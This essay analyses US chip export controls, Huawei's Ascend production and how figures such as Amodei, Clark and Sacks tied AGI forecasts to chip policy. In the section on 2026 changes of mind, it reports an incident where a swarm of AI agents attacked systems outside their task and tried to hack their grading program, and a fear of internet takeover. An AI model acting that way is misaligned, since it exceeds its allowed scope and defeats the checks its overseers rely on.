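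A July 2026 paper described using Ascend chips for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text. This shows that the chips can handle part of training, but probably one of the easier parts to move onto them. Patel and colleagues note that most of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference. A complete Ascend training run that produced a near-frontier model would be much stronger evidence.

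Beijing's decisions also suggest that Huawei's chips are not yet good enough for training. According to AsiaOne, in July 2026 officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cited analysts who thought Beijing was temporarily easing a training bottleneck. Chinese officials want companies to buy from Huawei, so they would have had little reason to make this exception if Ascend chips had been adequate for training.

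### Whether the controls created a rival

Huawei's growth since October 2022 doesn't show what would have happened without the controls. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei released CANN, its software for Ascend chips, in 2018, a year before Washington first blacklisted the company. The controls therefore did not create Ascend or China's wish to stop depending on foreign chips.

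They may still have sped both up. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Part of the reason may predate 2022, since the US had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. But Huawei would have had much less reason to build its own factories if it could have bought the dies it wanted from TSMC.

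The argument becomes clearer if one separates controls on finished chips from controls on the parts and machines needed to make them:

| | Nvidia may sell to China | Nvidia may not sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| **Huawei can buy parts and machines** | Huawei can expand but must compete for customers | Huawei can expand and has the market to itself |
| **Huawei can't buy parts and machines** | Huawei struggles to expand and must compete | Huawei has plenty of customers but can't supply them |

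The right-hand column raises demand for Huawei's chips, and the bottom row cuts their supply. Since late 2024, US policy has mostly been in the bottom-right cell, with gaps. Huawei's 60% price increase is what one would expect from higher demand and lower supply.

The controls have had a large effect on Huawei's chip supply. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 4.5 times what Epoch AI expects it to produce. The estimate assumes that SMIC could have made all the dies without a major setback, but even half as many chips would have been more than double Epoch's forecast.

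This is strong evidence for the controls on memory and machines, but it doesn't address Huang's main complaint that Nvidia can't sell chips. Although Epoch AI and McGuire both show that Huawei is weak, much of that weakness comes from controls on parts and machines. The US could keep those controls, including the HBM ban, while selling H200s to China, which is close to the Trump administration's position since December 2025.

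### The case for selling to China

Huang's case is best understood as an argument that giving up China's market helps Huawei learn. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that in April 2026 he called giving up that market "a disservice to our country". When Nvidia had 95% of it, few Chinese developers needed to use CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips. Now they have to, and the faults they find help Huawei improve it. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade, but thinks this process could make Huawei's chips improve faster than their specifications suggest. Nvidia built much of its lead in software by working with demanding customers. Chinese developers may help Huawei even more, because many publish their methods and want a Chinese alternative to succeed. Huawei would keep what it had learned even if Washington allowed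 sales again in 2030.

Scarcity also brings Huawei more money. If the 950DT cost $20,000 before the recent price increase, Huawei now gets $12,000 more for each one. On the 320,000 units Epoch AI estimates, that would be $3.8 billion over a full year of production, about half of what Huawei spent on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Part of this covers higher component costs, which Huawei cited as the reason for the increase, but competition from Nvidia would have made those costs harder to pass on.

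A stronger Huawei could then compete abroad, which would threaten the worldwide market share that Sacks and Huang want for American technology. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times.

### Whether Nvidia's sales would slow Huawei

In 2026, chips from Nvidia would mostly have added to Huawei's instead of replacing them, because Huawei could sell everything it made. By October, according to AsiaOne, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Prices like that suggest buyers wanted far more computing power than suppliers could provide. More H200s would have lowered Huawei's prices and profits, but probably not the number of chips it sold.

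Beijing also limits how many sales Nvidia can take from Huawei. Chinese officials were considering total approvals of fewer than 200,000 H200s, and James reported that companies had to keep most of the chips Washington had licensed for them outside the mainland. By reserving H200s for training, Beijing uses Nvidia's chips for work that Huawei's can't yet do well, while Huawei keeps the customers who run trained models. Those customers can still find faults in Huawei's CANN software and help pay for the company's next generation of chips.

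McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That became less convincing when Washington approved a much better chip and Beijing was still holding back large-scale imports almost a year later. China might be waiting for Blackwell, but it would be giving up a lot of computing power in the meantime. The simpler explanation is that Beijing is serious about self-sufficiency and makes exceptions when it needs them.

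The RTX Pro 5500 orders are the best evidence that allowing Nvidia to sell to China could slow Huawei. If Beijing lets in most of those 3 million cards, Nvidia would have a large share of the market for running models, and some developers might put off moving to Huawei's CANN software. If Beijing blocks them, as it blocked most of the H200s, American permission to sell would again have done little to slow Huawei.

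### Whether 2027 or 2035 matters

An invented example puts numbers on the trade-off between giving China more computing power now and slowing Huawei later. Suppose Huawei produces 0.9 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and its output grows by 60% a year if Nvidia can't sell to China. From 2027, Nvidia could sell China 3 million H200s a year. In one version these sales cut Huawei's growth to 45%, and in the other Beijing protects Huawei so well that its growth doesn't change. The table shows China's new computing power each year, in millions of H100-equivalents:

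| Year | No sales | Sales slow Huawei | Sales don't slow Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 2030 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| 2031 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| 2035 | 61.8 | 28.5 | 64.8 |

Chip sales to China triple its supply in 2027 whether or not they slow Huawei. If they don't slow Huawei, China has more computing power in every year than it would without the sales. If they do, China gets less new computing power from 2031 onwards, and less than half as much in 2035. But chips last several years, and the total China has acquired since the start of 2027 stays higher until 2033.

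Someone who expects a decisive advance in AI in 2027 therefore has good reason to oppose the sales, even if Huang is right about the long run. The case is stronger now because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out just as its Chinese suppliers are starting to expand. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The gain would be much smaller under Beijing's actual limits, since 200,000 H200s equal less than a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output.

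If 2035 is the year that matters, Huang's argument has a real chance of being right, but only if Nvidia's sales to China slow Huawei's growth for years. A small difference in growth is enough if it lasts, as the 45% and 60% growth rates in the example show. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 makes such a slowdown doubtful, though China might relax its limits if Nvidia could promise steady supplies that no later president would cut off.

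Epoch AI's production estimates stop at 2030, and it expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after that. The estimates of Huawei's output therefore can't show what will happen by 2035. If the machines work, the limits that keep Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's output today may no longer apply. Otherwise, Huawei could still be unable to make enough chips in 2035, even with excellent software and eager customers.

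## Whether the camps changed their positions

The best chip policy depends partly on when AI makes a decisive advance, so anyone who changed their forecast had a reason to reconsider what the US should sell to China. Between January 2025 and December 2026, a few prominent people changed their forecasts and a few changed their positions on chip exports, but there is little sign that one change led to the other. More often, people kept their position on exports and gave new reasons for it.

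### Dario Amodei before and after R1

Amodei's position is the easiest to follow because he wrote about chips two weeks before R1 came out and again nine days after. On 6 January 2025 Amodei and Pottinger forecast AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027. They asked the incoming administration to track exports of AI hardware and keep the largest data centres in the US and its closest partners. They also wanted it to limit sales of American-designed chips to countries that China might use to get round the controls, allowing them only for data centres that met verifiable security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. They cited the head of ASML, who expected the limits on chipmaking machines to leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

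After R1, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, and wrote that DeepSeek's releases did not change this. His definition of such AI had changed slightly, and his predicted date had barely moved. He still wanted strict controls and now also called for a ban on the H20, which the earlier article had not mentioned. He may have favoured that ban all along.

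Amodei's reasoning changed more. The January article said that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be stronger for decades. The essay on R1 described two possible outcomes. If China got millions of chips, both countries would have very powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. R1 made the first outcome easier to imagine because it showed that Chinese engineers could make good use of the chips. Amodei could therefore say that controls mattered more than they had a week earlier without changing his forecast.

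Amodei's forecast slipped a little in 2026. In January he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, Quartz reported. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called it likely if more computing power kept producing better models for another year or two. That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the end of his window had moved about six months later. If the forecast were driving his policy, one would expect him to ask for looser controls, but he was asking for tougher ones, including the MATCH Act and Overwatch.

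Anthropic's explanation of China's progress also changed. In January 2025 Amodei credited DeepSeek's talented engineers, took no position on whether they had used distillation, and denied that R1 showed the export controls would always have loopholes. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) still acknowledged the talent but said loopholes and distillation had also helped China stay close. It argued that stopping both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also favored such a lead on safety grounds, because companies in a very close race may release models too quickly.

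Some of this reflects new evidence, such as the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities by itself. But Amodei's June essay overstated what export controls could achieve. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines, although his own company hoped for at most a two-year lead.

### What eight people said

The table lists what eight people said about timelines and chips. A blank cell doesn't mean the person had no view or never expressed one.

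| Person | Date | Timeline claim | Chip policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 6 January 2025 | Smarter than Nobel winners in most fields by 2027 | Keep the controls and close gaps |
| | After R1, January 2025 | Smarter than almost all humans in 2026–2027 | Enforce the controls and ban the H20 |
| | June 2026 | Likely within a year or two if scaling continues | Expand and tighten the controls |
| Clark | June 2025 | Powerful AI possible by late 2026 or early 2027 | Strengthen the controls |
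| | After GPT-5, September 2025 | Very powerful AI in 2026–2027 | Opposed H20 sales |
| | May 2026 | 60% chance that AI trains its successor alone by the end of 2028 | |
| Sacks | July 2025 | | Make American AI a world standard, like the dollar |
| | After GPT-5, August 2025 | AGI overhyped; no rapid takeoff so far | |
| | January 2026 | | Opposed Overwatch |
| Krishnan | After GPT-5, August 2025 | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | |
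| Huang | May 2025 | | Don't give up China's market |
| | April 2026 | | Giving it up is "a disservice to our country" |
| Moolenaar | December 2024 | | Raised gaps in the controls on Chinese chip firms |
| | June 2025 | | "Airtight" controls and location checks |
| | August 2025 | | His committee proposed limited sales under a cap |
| Banks | 2025 | | Serve American buyers first |
| | July 2026 | | Ban exports of the best chips for 18 months |
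| Marcus | After R1, early 2025 | Offered a bet against Amodei's AI by the end of 2027 | |
| | After GPT-5, August–September 2025 | AGI by 2027 a remote chance | |

Only Amodei and Clark gave both a forecast and a chip policy more than once. For the other six, these statements can't show whether a changed forecast led to a changed policy. Banks, for instance, first backed a bill on who gets priority for chips, then one banning exports of the best chips. Trump approved H200 sales between the two bills. Banks may also have shortened his timeline, but he gave no date for AGI in support of either bill.

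It is harder to tell whether Moolenaar changed his position. At the June hearing, he asked for "airtight export controls" and called AI the space race of this century, but gave no date for AGI (U.S. House of Representatives, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). In August, after the decision to let Nvidia sell the H20, his committee proposed letting China buy chips slightly better than its own, up to a limit. This sounds softer than what he asked for in June, though a government can strictly enforce a rule that allows some sales.

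Huang's policy position stayed the same throughout. He acknowledged smuggling at the Senate hearing in December 2026, but this was a concession about enforcement and didn't require him to change his mind about legal exports.

Public statements are also an imperfect guide to belief. Executives speak to customers, investors and regulators at the same time, and officials may have to defend a decision they argued against in private. People can also change their minds about AGI a great deal without changing their position on exports. A senator who stops expecting AGI soon, for example, may still want controls for military reasons. Statements made before a release are the most useful, because nobody could have adapted them to fit it.

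Expecting a short timeline does not commit anyone to one camp. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who warned the June hearing about losing control of AI, described a race with China for commercial and military advantage and a race of "humanity against time" to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. He wanted to keep American technology from China, but also to supply allies with American AI before they had to choose a less friendly alternative. He favoured limited talks with Beijing if superintelligence looked close.

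### Whether GPT-5 changed the export camp

Sacks compared American AI with the dollar in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, so the launch can't have persuaded him that worldwide market share mattered. This supports Mowshowitz's claim that GPT-5 was only a new talking point for the export camp, though Mowshowitz didn't quote any earlier statement by Sacks to back it up.

Others close to Trump had similar concerns before either release. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued on 7 January in *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance* (O'Brien, 2025) that whichever country dominated the technology sector would probably win the contest between the US and China. He warned that Huawei had rebuilt itself around AI after Trump stopped it from controlling the world's 5G networks. His article is evidence that this worry about Huawei was not a response to a disappointing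 chatbot, though it doesn't show what Sacks thought.

Mowshowitz's claim about Sacks's view of AGI has weaker support. Neither the dollar comparison nor Sacks's remark in January 2025 about China outcompeting the US included a forecast. GPT-5 could have lengthened his timeline without changing his policy. The same is true of Krishnan. The "now" in his phrase "now effectively proven wrong" suggests that recent events had strengthened his opinion, but there is no earlier forecast to compare it with.

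Marcus had offered to bet against Amodei's AI timeline months before GPT-5 launched, so the launch reinforced a view he already held.

An argument that didn't cause a policy can still help people defend it, so Mowshowitz also went too far when he said that GPT-5 "changes nothing". After Trump approved H200 sales, Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts". A 2026 Brookings essay answered critics like him by arguing that if superintelligence isn't imminent, the administration may be right to loosen the controls. The essay links a long timeline to a looser chip policy unusually directly. But it came after the decision, so it shows how people could justify the sales and isn't evidence of why officials approved them.

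GPT-5 had no visible effect on Anthropic's position either. Five weeks after the launch, in written answers to Congress from 10 September (*Questions for the Record*), Clark (2025) still expected very powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, much as he had in June. He opposed H20 sales because they would help China during those years, and he didn't mention GPT-5. In December another Anthropic witness, Chhabra (2025), told senators that the one point to remember from the hearing was the importance of access to advanced chips.

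### Whether R1 changed the restriction camp

Mowshowitz's test gives a similar result for the other side. Amodei and Moolenaar had both pressed for tighter controls before R1 came out, so R1 can't have caused their support. At the June hearing, Moolenaar cited DeepSeek as an example of China exploiting American technology, then promoted his bill on chip locations.

R1 changed what some people in the camps believed about China. Clark told Congress that it had "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to six. Anthropic kept the same policy despite this large revision. A smaller lead can support either camp, since it makes the remaining months more valuable but also raises doubts about whether the controls are working.

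It was optimistic to say the gap had narrowed only "temporarily", because it had not widened again by May 2025. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's updated R1, released that month, was also about six months behind in most areas. Clark had a better argument in September, because DeepSeek had not released another major model and had reportedly struggled to train one on Huawei's chips.

The size of the gap also depended on the task. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, reported a test that asked each model to speed up the training of another AI model, which is close to the ability that a takeoff would require:

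| Model or person | Release | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Original R1 | January 2025 | 0.4% |
| Updated R1 | May 2025 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | October 2024 | 26.25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200% |
| Experienced software engineer | | 400% |

Someone worried mainly about takeoff could reasonably have found these results reassuring, because the updated R1 did much worse than an American model seven months older. But Anthropic, which designed the tests, competes with DeepSeek. Clark called for the government to develop its own tests, which would be a better basis for policy.

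Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's resources also changed during the year. In January Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies. By September Clark was telling Congress that it suffered from fundamental resource limits, citing its founder's complaint of a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. DeepSeek's difficulties with Huawei's chips may justify the later description, but Anthropic recommended strict controls in both cases.

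### Changes of mind in 2026

Amodei made the clearest change of policy, but it concerned how fast American companies should develop AI. He had spent 2025 arguing that the US must build powerful AI first. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments.

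Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time.

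Amodei still supported chip controls after this change. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. The controls now had the further purpose of protecting the American lead while American companies slowed down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his November estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead if Chinese companies kept working at full speed. Beijing's hostile reply suggests that coordination with China, the last step of his plan, will be difficult while he also wants to deny it chips.

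Clark moved in a similar direction. In June 2025 he told Congress that the US could win the race to powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough without safety. Fortune (2026) reported that a year later he and his colleague Marina Favaro were urging an industry-wide pause.

It is less clear whether Clark's timeline changed. In May 2026 he gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that he put the chance at 30% by 2027. If powerful AI could train its successor without help, these figures look more cautious than his 2025 forecast. But in 2025 he said only that such AI "could be buildable" by early 2027, which might be compatible with a 30% chance.

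OpenAI is the best example of a changed position on chips themselves. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped pushing for controls on China by October 2026, according to congressional aides and lobbyists who spoke to Politico. Forecasters were bringing their AGI dates forward that year, so the change runs against the idea that shorter timelines lead people to support controls. Ending that lobbying falls short of endorsing chip sales, though, and OpenAI could still have held the same opinion.

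Sacks, by contrast, kept to his position as the models improved. By June 2026 he had left his post as the White House's "AI czar". Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that Sacks believed the US was six to nine months ahead and that too much regulation could end that lead. This view is in tension with his support for H200 sales, because supplying a rival with better chips could also end such a small lead. He could answer that the influence gained from the sales outweighs the lost months, but he would need to compare the two.

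In September David Sacks called public concern about AI "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, which still described him as a top adviser to Trump. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he had suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". He made both remarks before METR published its finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sacks had conceded in August 2025 that the situation could change, so his response to that finding will be a fairer test of whether evidence can change his position.

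The White House did become more cautious about the models. It opposed wider access to Mythos, and in June Amodei welcomed an executive order that gave the government a somewhat larger role in AI. Brief curbs in July on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models departed more directly from the policy of selling American AI to the world. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reported on the curbs. Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, said they were meant to keep infrastructure safe.

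That explanation depends on what the models could already do, not on a forecast of AGI. The new caution also applied only partly to chips, since the remote-access rule and the Qatari deal came within days of each other.
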